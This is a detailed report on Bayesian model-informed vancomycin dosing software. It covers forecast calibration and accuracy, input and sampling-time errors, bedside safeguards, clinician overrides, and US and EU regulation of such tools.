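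Results from other drugs show that calibration can be good or very bad. *Compartment-driven Gaussian processes for uncertainty quantification of pharmacokinetic exposures* (Palta-Hill, Engelhardt and Tam, 2026) describes a method that starts from compartment equations but lets the curve depart from them where they do not fit the data. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* (Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks for tacrolimus that predicted exposure at a later visit better than Bayesian estimation did. However, their nominal 95% intervals for AUC contained the true value for only 46% of patients in one analysis and 32% in another, so a doctor who took them at face value would be far too confident.

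For antibiotics, Woodward finds that the uncertainty of individual MAP estimates "appears to be largely unaddressed". A hospital with software that displays intervals could start by counting how often the next measured level falls inside them. It should count patients with changing kidney function separately, because good coverage in stable patients could hide poor coverage in the patients most at risk.

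### How accurate do forecasts need to be?

The target range allows an error of only 20% on either side of 500. If the errors are log-normal and unbiased, the best possible dose (one with a forecast AUC24 of 490) has these chances of being on target:

| Spread of the forecast error | Best possible chance of being on target |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 15% | 82% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 30% | 50% |

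Rounding to practical doses lowers these figures a little, which is why the worked patient's chance is 91% rather than 96%. To be 80% sure of being on target, a doctor needs a spread of about 16% or less.

Published limits are looser than that and vary between papers. *Prediction of Vancomycin Area Under the Curve With Trough Concentrations Only*, a study of models for children, accepts a bias within 15% and prefers a relative root mean square error below 20%. *The Bayesian-Based Area under the Curve of Vancomycin* accepts a mean absolute error of up to 20% in trough levels. Both cite earlier papers for their limits. For tacrolimus, Maurel and colleagues accept an AUC estimate within 20% of the true value. The Hamburg study of stem-cell patients, *Towards precision dosing of vancomycin*, says no limit is widely accepted.

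Whether a 20% limit on forecast error matches the target range depends on how the error is measured. If every AUC24 forecast were within 20%, a dose aimed at 500 would put almost everyone on target. Even with the best dose, about three patients in ten would miss the target if 20% is the root mean square error, and about four in ten if it is the mean absolute error. A limit based on the share of patients who end up on target would be more useful to a hospital than any of these.

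Making forecasts much more precise than the target also has little benefit. Woodward simulated 200 patients whose chance of recovery rose smoothly with the ratio of AUC24 to MIC, then searched for the cutoff that best separated recoveries from failures. The best cutoff was 296, but repeating the search on random resamples of the same patients also gave 268, 407 and 531. The MIC adds further uncertainty because laboratories measure it only to within a doubling. With a reported MIC of 2 mg/L, an AUC24 of exactly 200 could correspond to a ratio anywhere between about 100 and 200.

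Individual forecasts can still be useful. A patient with an AUC24 of 900 needs a smaller dose under any plausible target. A forecast with a 20% spread is precise enough to show that, but not precise enough to justify a dose change when the estimate moves from 590 to 610.

### When clinicians and software disagree

*Observed Trough-Based Vancomycin Dosing Decisions Versus Model-Predicted Bayesian AUC-Guided Recommendations* compared doctors' dosing decisions with what software would have advised for 52 adults at a Saudi hospital in 2025. The researcher later took the steady-state trough each patient's doctors had and entered it into VancoCalc, a free Bayesian calculator. An estimated AUC24 below 400 counted as a reason to raise the dose, 400 to 600 as a reason to keep it, and above 600 as a reason to lower it.

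| Doctors' decision | Software: raise | Software: keep | Software: lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise (16 patients) | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Keep (29) | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Lower (7) | 0 | 0 | 7 |

They agreed for 26 patients (50%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24. In most disagreements, the software favoured less drug.

The study doesn't show who was right. It used one trough per patient and fixed cut-offs, and didn't account for uncertainty. Under its rule, the AUC24 of 612 in the worked example is a reason to lower the dose, even though there is a 42% chance that the patient's exposure is already on target. Some of the disagreements are probably over similarly uncertain cases.

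Among the 14 patients whose dose the doctors kept and the software would have lowered, troughs ranged from 5.6 to 42.7 mg/L. A steady trough of 42.7 means an AUC24 of at least 1,025, so that dose was too high regardless of the model. But a patient with a steady trough of 5.6 would need peaks of about 68 mg/L or more after each dose to have an AUC24 above 600. Such peaks are hard to believe at ordinary doses, so the estimate may reflect the population model more than the patient. An interval and a measure of fit in the software's display would help doctors tell these two cases apart.

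Of the 12 patients who developed kidney injury, the software would have lowered the dose in seven, while the doctors lowered it in two. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't mean the software's advice would have prevented any injuries, and falling kidney function could itself have raised the AUC24 estimates.

### What the software shows by default

A busy pharmacist may accept the first reasonable dose on the screen, so small choices in the display can affect many patients. InsightRX's *One small nudge for vancomycin dosing* (2026) describes a change to the company's dosing table, which showed the AUC24 each dose would produce at steady state. Because some patients accumulate the drug slowly, the company offered hospitals an extra column with the AUC from 24 to 48 hours after the dosing decision. In the company's example, 750 mg every 12 hours gives an AUC24 of 402 at steady state but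 only 340 in that earlier period. With 1,250 mg, the figures are 503 and 410.

The company compared target attainment in the year before and the year after the change. At 34 hospital systems that opted in, attainment over the whole course of treatment rose by 1.4 percentage points (P = 0.005), or about one more patient on target for every 71 treated. At 34 matched systems without the column, it rose by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

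The hospital systems chose whether to add the column, and those that did may have been improving their dosing in other ways too. The company doesn't report a direct test of the difference between the two groups. Its P values imply a P value of roughly 0.15 for that difference of about 1.1 points, so it could easily be chance. But the column costs almost nothing and addresses a real problem, so a hospital doesn't need strong evidence to switch it on.

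The default population model may matter more. InsightRX found in *Thomson model results in higher vancomycin AUC target attainment rates* that the Goti models overestimated drug levels when no blood had yet been drawn. This, together with cautious prescribing and the time the drug takes to accumulate, led to underdosing at first. The company therefore recommended a version of the Thomson model, and it reports that target attainment was better in a later before-and-after analysis, with no increase in adverse events.

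The extra column still gives only a point estimate. A column showing each dose's chance of being on target would take no more space. For the patient in the worked example, it would show 91% for 750 mg and 42% for 1,000 mg. Hospitals would first need to check that those percentages were calibrated.

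## How do dose recommendations go wrong in practice?

In the worked example, the 91% chance of being on target holds only if the program has the right doses, times and levels, and if the patient's clearance stays roughly the same. On a busy ward, either condition can fail without anyone noticing.

### Wrong inputs

*Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) reports a randomised trial of InsightRX software at hospitals in Ghent and Bruges, Belgium. It lists 78 departures from the protocol among 155 adults, many involving consent forms or repeat samples that were not taken on time. The software group had 47 of the 78, but its protocol had more steps to get wrong, so the count doesn't show that software causes errors.

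Other entries describe problems that directly affect dosing. Six patients received an infusion at the wrong rate, and a seventh received a 24-hour infusion in 12 hours. One infusion stopped for 10 hours and another for 22, with no documented reason. Staff left three levels out of the calculations and used a weight of 80 kg for a patient who weighed 97 kg. In five entries, nobody saved the calculations, which made it impossible to monitor the AUC. Some of these mistakes were harmless. For example, the recommended dose did not change when the team later added one of the omitted levels.

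An interruption can cause much more harm if nobody enters it in the dosing program. Suppose a patient with a clearance of 4 L/h and a volume of 50 L is on a steady infusion of 2,000 mg a day, with a level of 20.8 mg/L and an AUC24 of 500. The infusion stops for ten hours, and a nurse then draws a level of 9.4 mg/L. If the program assumes the infusion never stopped, its estimate of clearance will be too high. With the same 30% spread and 15% residual error as before, the MAP estimate is 7.6 L/h, and the program recommends about 3,800 mg a day. The true AUC24 on that dose would be about 950. The fit would still look reasonable, because the predicted level of 11.0 mg/L is not far from the measured 9.4.

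The dosing history in the software for one Ghent patient contained a false gap between two doses. The gap seemed to explain a low level on the first day, so the software advised keeping the dose. At 65 hours the level was 11.8 mg/L, equivalent to a steady AUC24 of 283. The team repeated the calculation, got the same advice and couldn't work out what had gone wrong. Deschepper classes the event as minor because it had no effect on the trial's main outcome. That is puzzling, since the main outcome was exposure between 48 and 72 hours, a period that includes the 65-hour level.

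Blood samples can also pick up drug from the infusion line. In Bruges, a level came back as 28 mg/L, probably because a nurse had stopped the infusion but hadn't flushed the line. A true steady level of 28 mg/L would mean an AUC24 of 672 mg·h/L. The level was flagged in InsightRX, and the team eventually excluded it, but staff had apparently already adjusted the dose because of it.

Surprising levels are sometimes real, though. Another patient in the trial had a level of 80.6 mg/L a day after starting treatment, and staff judged that the sample was sound. A filter that discards everything above 50 mg/L, like the one van Os and colleagues applied to their research data, would have removed it.

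#### Sampling times

Timing errors are less dramatic but probably far more common. In a patient with a clearance of 4 L/h who receives 1,000 mg every 12 hours, the true trough is 12.9 mg/L, but a sample drawn two hours early reads 15.2 mg/L. If a pharmacist enters that result as a trough, the estimated AUC24 rises from 500 to about 550 mg·h/L.

That error wouldn't change the dose, but it could in a patient who clears the drug faster. With a clearance of 5.4 L/h, the true AUC24 is 370. The program would estimate about 380 with the correct sampling time and about 430 with the wrong one, so an inadequate dose would appear to be on target. *Early Vancomycin Concentrations and the Applications of a Pharmacokinetic Extrapolation Method* also warns against reading early levels as troughs.

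Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of blood sampling time deviations on vancomycin therapeutic drug monitoring* that 86% of 160 samples from a Chinese hospital were taken early, most often by three to four hours. They used a Bayesian program to predict what each true trough would have been, then checked whether the early level and the predicted trough gave the same result against the target of 10 to 20 mg/L.

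| How early | Samples | Median overestimate of trough | Target status misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 16 | 10.8% | 0% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 15 | 19.0% | 46.7% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 65 | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Over 4 hours | 41 | 35.4% | 48.8% |

The overestimates fit the worked example, where two hours made a 17% difference. The misjudgements are more erratic because the groups are small (46.7% is seven patients) and the result depends on how close each level was to a limit. The true troughs were also predicted rather than measured. Guo, Wang and colleagues suggest accepting samples taken up to an hour early and correcting or repeating the rest, but they call the one-hour cutoff exploratory.

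Bayesian software can make this correction automatically if it has the actual time. In *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in clinical practice*, Swartling, Hamberg and colleagues (2024) observed nurses at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden and compared the actual times of samples and doses with the documented ones. The two were within 15 minutes of each other for 81% of 105 samples and 90% of 143 doses, but some errors were as large as 67 minutes. The researchers' simulations suggested that errors of 15 or even 30 minutes were acceptable. In the worked example, a 15-minute error changes the estimated AUC24 by about 1%.

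Other hospitals may keep much worse records, especially when nobody checks them. *Experience of Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring in Two Multidisciplinary Hospitals in Latvia* reports correct dose and sampling times in 97% of cases at a hospital with a monitoring protocol and 19% at one without. Late doses also cause confusion if the chart shows only the scheduled time. *Investigation of subtherapeutic vancomycin levels* (Liu, 2024), an audit at an English hospital, found that 18 of 45 patients with low levels had a dose started at the wrong time, half of them more than four hours late.

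Connecting the software to the hospital record prevents copying mistakes, but it also imports any errors already there. *Model-Informed Precision Dosing of Vancomycin in Hospitalized Children* (Frymoyer, Schwenk and colleagues, 2020) reports that a children's hospital at Stanford tested its connection on about 25 patients over three months before using it for care. The screen lists all doses and levels in chronological order, which makes an odd gap easier to spot. Pharmacists can correct an entry, and the program marks the change for later users.

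### Patients unlike the model

A model can be nearly unbiased on average across a hospital and still give inaccurate forecasts for individual patients. Gastmans and colleagues tested five model-based methods on their 308 pairs of levels from Leuven. Average bias was small, between −5.4% and 3.2%, but only 38% to 46% of individual forecasts were within the hospital's error limit of 2 mg/L for levels below 20 mg/L and 10% for higher levels.

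That limit is strict, so it is perhaps fairer to check whether the forecasts correctly classed the second level as low, on target or high. They did so 48% to 56% of the time. Since 48% of the second levels were on target, predicting "on target" every time would have done about as well as the worst method. The forecasts did slightly worse in intensive care.

The Ghent trial excluded patients in intensive care, patients on dialysis and anyone with a starting creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL. These include many of the hardest patients to dose, so the trial's error log probably underestimates the errors to expect when a hospital uses the software for everyone.

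### Patients who change

The patient in the main worked example has an estimated clearance of 3.27 L/h, and 750 mg every 12 hours should give an AUC24 of 459. If clearance then falls by 30%, to 2.29 L/h, the same dose leads to an AUC24 of 656, even though the forecast was correct when the pharmacist made it.

Creatinine rises slowly after kidney function falls. Suppose the patient has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, a creatinine clearance of 70 mL/min and 42 L of body water, and creatinine clearance suddenly drops by 30%. Creatinine will eventually reach 1.43 mg/dL, but it is only 1.15 after six hours and 1.24 after 12 hours, short of the 0.3 mg/dL rise that counts as kidney injury under the more sensitive definition. If a model assumes that vancomycin clearance is inversely proportional to creatinine, its forecast from the six-hour value would be an AUC24 of about 530, well within the target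 range.

Doctors and pharmacists often have early clues that a patient's kidney function may be worsening, such as low blood pressure or falling urine output. An intensive-care pharmacist interviewed for *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* (Liu, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) said that the effect of poor blood flow on the kidneys might not be visible for another day or two. Most population models don't take these early clues as inputs.

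Repeat vancomycin levels help detect a fall in clearance, but this takes time. In the example, the expected trough is 13.0 mg/L, and the next two troughs after clearance falls are 16.4 and 18.3 mg/L. With a residual error of 15%, the 16.4 could easily be due to chance, but the 18.3 is hard to dismiss.

#### Dialysis

Dialysis changes clearance abruptly and on a schedule, so the software needs the start and stop times of each session. In Xu and colleagues' review, clearance is 2.4 L/h between sessions and 5.97 L/h during them. At those rates, a patient who has a ten-hour session every day averages about 3.9 L/h, and roughly 1,940 mg a day gives an AUC24 of 500. If the sessions stop and the dose doesn't change, the AUC24 rises towards 810. This can happen when a filter clots or a session is cancelled and nobody enters it in the software.

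Users should also check whether the model uses the dialysis information. *A prospective feasibility study evaluating the implementation of model-informed precision dosing* (Bayraktar, Kaşıkcı and colleagues, 2026) reports that InsightRX took account of haemodialysis in critically ill children in Ankara, but lists only weight, age and creatinine as covariates for the vancomycin model. Unless the program made a separate adjustment, recording dialysis would not have changed the forecast.

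### Unstable estimates

Sometimes the inputs are right and the patient is stable, but the calculation is too sensitive to small changes in the data. Hughes and colleagues left the Carreno model out of their selection algorithm. They report from practical experience that small changes in covariates or sample timing led to large shifts in its parameter estimates, but they give no figures or cause. The model was based on 12 patients, which may be too few to determine its parameters well.

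When the sum that MAP estimation minimises has one clear minimum, a small change in the inputs moves the minimum only slightly. But some models can have two minima of almost equal depth. Suppose the sum is 2.00 at a clearance of 3 L/h and 2.05 at 5 L/h. On 2,000 mg a day, these clearances give AUC24 values of 667 and 400. If correcting the patient's recorded weight raised the first sum by 0.1, the program would switch its estimate from 3 to 5 L/h. The full posterior distribution would show both possibilities.

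A program has more room to misinterpret an unexpected level when the model's parameters vary very widely between patients. In the version of the Thomson model that Frymoyer and colleagues describe, the spread is 27% for clearance but 130% for the peripheral volume and 149% for the flow between compartments. A single level gives little information about the last two, but they affect how much of the difference from the predicted level the program attributes to clearance and how much to distribution.

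The recommended dose can also jump when the software switches models. If the software switches at a body mass index of 40, a small correction to a patient's height or weight can make it use different equations.

Most estimates are less sensitive to assumptions and inputs than this. When Deschepper recalculated exposure in the Ghent trial with a prior weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the number of patients on target changed by one. A pharmacist who is unsure about a case can run a similar check by changing the entered sampling time by 15 minutes. If the estimated AUC24 changes by 20% instead of 1%, the patient needs another level or a different model.

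### Ignoring the advice, or trusting it too much

The best figures on overrides come from hypothetical decisions. In 2020, Liu, Barreto and colleagues gave 13 Mayo Clinic pharmacists eight intensive-care cases each, asked them to choose a dose, and then showed them an AI tool's recommendation. The pharmacists' doses differed from the tool's in 88 of 104 cases. They kept their own dose in 69 of the 88 (78%), even though most had said that such a tool could improve their decisions.

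Participants in the study wanted to know why the tool recommended a dose, whether its calculation included trends as well as the latest values, and how likely an overdose was. One said a 70% probability of overdosing might change their mind, while another wanted 95%. Most of those who changed their dose had already chosen one close to the tool's. The tool therefore had the least influence where its dose differed most from theirs, which is where it could do the most good or harm. The study can't show whether the tool's doses would have helped or harmed, because nobody received them.

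In *Would they accept it?*, interviews about a vancomycin advice service suggest how staff decide whether to trust a recommendation. One pharmacist said they felt more comfortable when the software and the progress notes agreed. Checking for agreement is sensible, but both may rely on the same outdated creatinine result.

Over-reliance is harder to measure, because a dose accepted after careful thought looks the same in the record as one accepted without any. The Ghent patient with the false gap is only a possible example, because the low level alone would have prompted many clinicians to raise the dose. The log also has the reverse case, in which a doctor set a dose of 1,900 mg a day and the software then recommended 1,500 mg.

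Little is published on how often these problems happen in routine care. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) found only 15 studies of routine use, 11 of them on vancomycin. It summarises drug exposure, clinical outcomes and the role of pharmacists, but gives no rates of overrides or software incidents. At Stanford, once the software was available throughout the hospital, pharmacists used it in about three quarters of monitored treatment courses, but that figure doesn't show how often they followed its advice.

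Software faults are also less likely to appear in published studies than in hospital incident systems and regulators' recall notices. Some may never be reported there either. The Ghent report's section on device deficiencies reads "Not applicable", even though the log includes the comment that it is "not clear what went wrong" in InsightRX for the patient with the false gap. The cause may have been a charting error rather than a software fault, but an unexplained recommendation deserves an incident report either way.

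#### Staffing and training

Advice often depends on a few trained people who work office hours. In the Uppsala plan, a dosing specialist interprets levels from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays, so a level that arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday gets no specialist advice until Monday. In Ghent, a patient in the software group restarted vancomycin on a Saturday, and after Sunday's level a doctor raised the dose by 500 mg without a software calculation.

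A different risk at larger services is that no prescriber routinely checks the pharmacist's dose. At Sentara Healthcare, an American hospital group, pharmacists managed vancomycin dosing without physician input. According to *Safety and Feasibility Assessment of a Pharmacy-Driven AUC/MIC Vancomycin Dosing Protocol*, 40 pharmacists handled about 150 consultations a day across 12 sites. That is about four each, which seems manageable if a consultation takes under ten minutes, as most of the Stanford pharmacists surveyed reported.

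Swartling and colleagues planned 15 minutes of training for nurses, mostly on recording times, and 45 minutes for doctors and pharmacists. People who run the software get individual mentoring on real cases. This division seems reasonable, but the researchers hadn't yet tested it, and they expected staff turnover to weaken the training's effect. In *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, a survey of 190 clinicians, 65% named licence costs as a barrier and half named a lack of institutional support for using and maintaining the software.

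### Safeguards at the bedside

No single check catches all of these errors:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility flag | Mistyped weights, gaps between doses, extreme levels | A believable error, such as a sample recorded two hours late |
| Fit plot | Levels that conflict with each other or with the model | A single wrong level that the model can fit |
| Repeat level | Contaminated samples, unrecorded interruptions, falling clearance | An error that staff repeat, such as the wrong infusion rate in the record |
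| Dose cap | Very large doses based on overestimated clearance | An ordinary dose that is too large for failing kidneys |
| Stopping rule | Dangerous accumulation, even when the model is wrong | Underdosing |

Fit ratings are easy to overvalue. In Ankara, InsightRX rated the fit to the first vancomycin level as good in 19 of 23 children, intermediate in one and poor in three. The poor ratings are useful warnings, but a wrong input can still produce a fairly close fit, as the unrecorded ten-hour interruption shows. A second level taken a few hours after the infusion restarted would reveal the mistake, because the level would have risen much faster than the program predicted.

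The Ankara team also checked each recommendation against the maximum dose in a drug reference, and the doctor made the final decision. A fixed maximum of 3,000 mg a day would have reduced the AUC24 in the interruption example from 950 to 750. Limiting the size of each change would work better in that example. If the pharmacist could raise the dose by no more than 25% after a single unexpected level, the patient would receive 2,500 mg a day and have an AUC24 of 625. This limit would delay the correction for a patient who really does clear the drug quickly, so a hospital that adopts it should also measure the level again early.

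A stopping rule, such as pausing the infusion for six hours after a level above 30 mg/L, needs no model, but staff have to carry it out. The Ghent log contains two cases in which they did not. The pause also lowers the level least in patients with low clearance, who need it most. Six hours without the drug brings a level of 32 mg/L down to 20 mg/L in a patient with a clearance of 4 L/h, but only to 25 mg/L in a patient with a clearance of 2 L/h. Staff should therefore measure the level again before restarting the infusion, and restart at a lower rate if the level has fallen slowly.

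## Who checks the software, and who answers for the dose?

Each hospital chooses its own bedside safeguards. Regulators review some medical software before it goes on sale, but the makers of two vancomycin programs, InsightRX Nova and DoseMeRx, say US law doesn't require this for theirs. In Europe, both makers market them as medical devices.

### The American tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to finalise its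 advice on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

Software must meet four conditions to be exempt. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, gives them in full, and the table applies them to a vancomycin calculator. The second and third columns are an interpretation, because the FDA's examples don't include a tool that helps clinicians calculate doses from drug levels.

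| Condition | Favours exemption | Favours device status |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs are not images, signals or patterns | One laboratory level a day | Many levels close together |
| Inputs are accepted medical information | Weight, creatinine, dose times | Data with no established link to dosing |
| Output supports a professional's judgement | Several regimens, each with a forecast AUC24 | One dose, presented as an instruction |
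| User can review the basis | Named model, visible inputs, hours to decide | Hidden model, or minutes to decide |

The first condition is hard to apply because the FDA treats a single test result as information and repeated measurements as a pattern, with a continuum between them. For example, software that suggests intravenous fluids from daily blood chemistry can be exempt, but software that estimates the size of a heart attack from several blood tests over 24 hours is a device. A vancomycin level every day or two resembles the first example, while a peak and trough from one dosing interval are closer to the second. Better sampling could therefore turn a calculator into a device, which would be odd. The 2026 text makes that less likely by adding that intermittent, point-in-time measurements generally don't form a pattern.

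Pharmacists count as health professionals under the third condition, but a program that gives them a single specific dose fails it. In January, however, the FDA said it won't enforce device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The 2022 guidance clearly treated single-answer software as a device, and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the new wording "a bit confusing".

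The guidance has no test for when only one option is appropriate. For the patient in the worked example, two regimens were almost equally likely to be on target, so a software maker could hardly argue that either was the only suitable dose. Listing several regimens is legally safer and gives the pharmacist more options to weigh.

Relying on the FDA's leniency is riskier than meeting all four conditions because the agency can withdraw that leniency for one product or a whole category, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Even fully exempt software can lose its exemption if the government finds, after public comment, that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

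The fourth condition depends partly on time. The FDA worries that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It therefore counts software as a device if it uses a blood level to detect poisoning with the heart drug digoxin and recommends the antidote. At a town hall in March, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff said that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device. A pharmacist adjusting tomorrow's vancomycin usually has time to review the calculation, while a doctor treating septic shock may not. The same equations could therefore be exempt for the first intended use and regulated for the second.

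#### Fixed equations and trained networks

US law has no separate rule for machine learning. According to the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), the FDA considers what role the software's output plays in a decision and whether a clinician can assess the basis for that output. At the town hall, FDA staff said that software built on a large language model could meet the fourth condition.

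Makers of trained networks will find this harder, though. The FDA gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA counts it as a device because doctors can't tell which variables influenced the advice, or whether the developers kept the training and validation data separate. The maker of a system like Nephrocast-V, which has 253 features, would have to explain which ones influenced a forecast.

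With a population model, a pharmacist can at least recalculate the a priori clearance from a published equation. Few pharmacists could reproduce a MAP estimate by hand, but they can compare the fitted curve with the measured levels. A program loses the advantage of being checkable if its maker doesn't show which model and error terms it uses.

### European device law

In the EU, a vancomycin dosing program is a medical device whether it offers one dose or several. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that has a medical purpose, is used for individual patients, and does more than store, send or search data. EU guidance revised in June 2025 lists therapy-recommendation software inside a health record as an example (a copy is available from Pharma Deutschland, a German industry association).

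Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in risk class IIa by default. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if they may cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong vancomycin dose can cause either kind of harm, so a literal reading points to IIb or III. A manufacturer could argue for a lower class on the grounds that a pharmacist reviews each dose and many errors show up in later blood levels.

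For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before the maker can apply the CE mark needed for sale. Under the older EU directive, DoseMeRx was in class I, where makers can usually certify their own products. According to *Medical device regulation*, a page from the publisher Elsevier, the European Commission gives devices certified under the old rules equal status during the transition, which ends on 31 December 2028 for the lower-risk classes. The class could still change. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission has proposed revising Rule 11 to match clinical risk more closely and avoid raising classes unnecessarily.

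Which regulation applies is also debatable. A separate regulation covers laboratory diagnostics, including software whose purpose depends substantially on laboratory data. In the worked example, the measured level had 89% of the weight in the clearance estimate, which is an argument for applying the diagnostics regulation. But the program also needs the patient's weight and dosing history, and DoseMe applied under the Medical Device Regulation.

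#### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, automatic logging and human oversight. AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, as one must for dosing software under Rule 11.

Those duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) moved the date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table from FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The rules may change again before then, because the Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for such products (Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

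A trained network is clearly AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions or recommendations. A fixed population model is harder to classify because it infers a patient's clearance from a blood level, but uses equations that people wrote and population values that stay the same in use.

### What the makers say about their products

The footer of InsightRX's *Press Releases* page states that Nova is not considered a medical device in the US and that the company has not submitted it to the FDA. DoseMe says in *Regulatory clearance* that it received "expert legal advice" that DoseMeRx is exempt, but that it still follows device standards for software development and risk management.

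The makers reached both conclusions themselves, and both pages appear to predate the 2026 guidance. Companies can ask the FDA for a formal determination, so a hospital could ask its supplier whether it has one.

In Europe, InsightRX announced a CE mark for Nova and said it had met the requirements of the European Medicines Agency, though that agency doesn't issue CE marks. DoseMe reported in May 2024 that it had applied for certification under the new regulation (DoseMe (2024)). The company also lists DoseMeRx as a class I device in Australia.

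In 2017 the FDA cleared myPKFiT, similar software for a clotting-factor drug used in haemophilia A. It estimates how a patient handles the drug from two blood samples instead of the recommended 9 to 11 (FDAnews' *Shire Web-Based Dosing Software Achieves FDA Clearance* (2017)). The US device database still listed it in 2025, as a web application that professionals use to calculate doses (National Library of Medicine's *myPKFiT for Healthcare Professionals* (2025)). The software went through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

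Innolitics' *NDC · Calculator, Drug Dose* reports 55 clearances for drug-dose calculators. The 20 most recent are mostly for insulin tools, and none of those 20 has vancomycin in its name. American hospitals therefore shouldn't assume that anyone outside the company that makes their vancomycin program has checked it.

### What approval doesn't test

Even after a full review, a hospital can't know how accurate the software will be in its own patients, because the maker's evidence comes from other hospitals. InsightRX calls its models "fully-validated", but that phrase has no agreed standard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, list the lack of standard criteria for judging model quality among the obstacles to using dosing models in practice.

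The software can also change after a hospital has tested it. In November 2023, InsightRX (2023) announced a more accurate vancomycin model for adults in software that hospitals were already using. The change may well have helped patients, but a hospital's earlier test results would not apply to the new model. If the software doesn't count as a medical device in the US, the FDA doesn't review the change.

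Each hospital's connection to its health record is different too, and only a test with local records will find the errors in it.

### Local testing and refitting

Before using the software, a hospital can run it on past patients' records and compare each forecast with the next measured level. It should repeat this at regular intervals and after every change to the model or the record system, with separate results for groups such as intensive-care and dialysis patients.

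Sample size limits what such a check can find. If individual forecast errors have a spread of 30%, the average bias in 100 patients is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. In 15 dialysis patients, the uncertainty is about 15 points, so a 10% bias could easily go unnoticed. Small hospitals would do better to pool their results.

Staff at Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, adjusted their dosing model after noticing that the software predicted unusually high kidney function in immobile patients and underpredicted their vancomycin exposure, according to a company release on ITDigest. This fits the problem of low creatinine in patients who have lost muscle. The release gives no figures for how much the forecasts improved.

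A hospital can go further and refit the whole model to its own data. This can correct errors that affect most local patients, and the studies described earlier found modest gains. But refitting can also build the hospital's recording errors into the model. Suppose nurses draw 40% of troughs two hours early but record the scheduled time. For a patient with a clearance of 4 L/h, each early level would make clearance look about 10% lower than it is. A model refitted to such data would underestimate typical clearance by about 4% and recommend doses that are slightly too low, even for patients whose samples were drawn on time.

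Frequent refitting creates another problem because the hospital's new data increasingly come from patients the software helped to dose. It also makes errors harder to trace unless staff record which version produced each recommendation. For most hospitals, switching to a better-suited published model is the safer first step. If a clear bias remains and the hospital has enough patients, it can refit the model, test it on later patients and leave it unchanged until the next planned review.

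A hospital that refits a dosing model also becomes a developer. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for AI models that academic hospitals build and use themselves, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). That seems sensible for refitted dosing models, since a bad model can harm patients even if the hospital never sells it.

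### Who is responsible for a wrong dose?

The US exemption is based on the assumption that a professional makes the decision, and cleared products rely on a similar assumption. The intended-use statement in Innolitics' *REACH ACCESS TELEMEDICINE DOSE CALCULATOR* requires careful consideration of the patient's full clinical status before dosing. A clinician can check that tool's weight-based calculation in seconds. But a pharmacist with ten minutes per patient can't audit a Bayesian program's model, and can only check its inputs and whether its curve is plausible.

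A fair division would make each party responsible for what it can control. The maker is responsible for the equations, the default model, its validation and clear notice of changes. The hospital chooses the product, tests it locally, maintains the link to the patient record and provides trained staff, including at weekends. The pharmacist checks the doses, times and levels and decides whether the forecast makes sense. The prescriber adds what the record may not show, such as a sudden drop in blood pressure, and is responsible for the order. Where pharmacists manage vancomycin without a doctor's input, they take on most of the prescriber's role.

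Blame can be hard to assign, as in the case of the Ghent patient whose record contained a false gap between doses. The hospital was responsible for the record, the maker for whether the program made the gap obvious, and the clinicians for keeping the dose after a low level. The FDA's guidance doesn't settle how a court would divide liability in such a case. That would depend on local law and the contract between the hospital and the maker.

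Device status also affects whether others learn of a fault. Makers of regulated dose calculators must report malfunctions to the FDA, which accepts summary reports for this category (FDA's *Product Classification*). Makers of exempt software don't have to, so hospitals' contracts should require suppliers to disclose faults found elsewhere.

### Research by the companies that sell the tools

InsightRX employees wrote or co-wrote much of the research on flattened priors and model selection described earlier, and the two largest datasets also came from the company's work. Customers' records let a company study patient groups too rare for a single hospital to assemble. The employees' papers include unflattering results, such as the large errors from extreme flattening and the modest gains from machine-learning selection.

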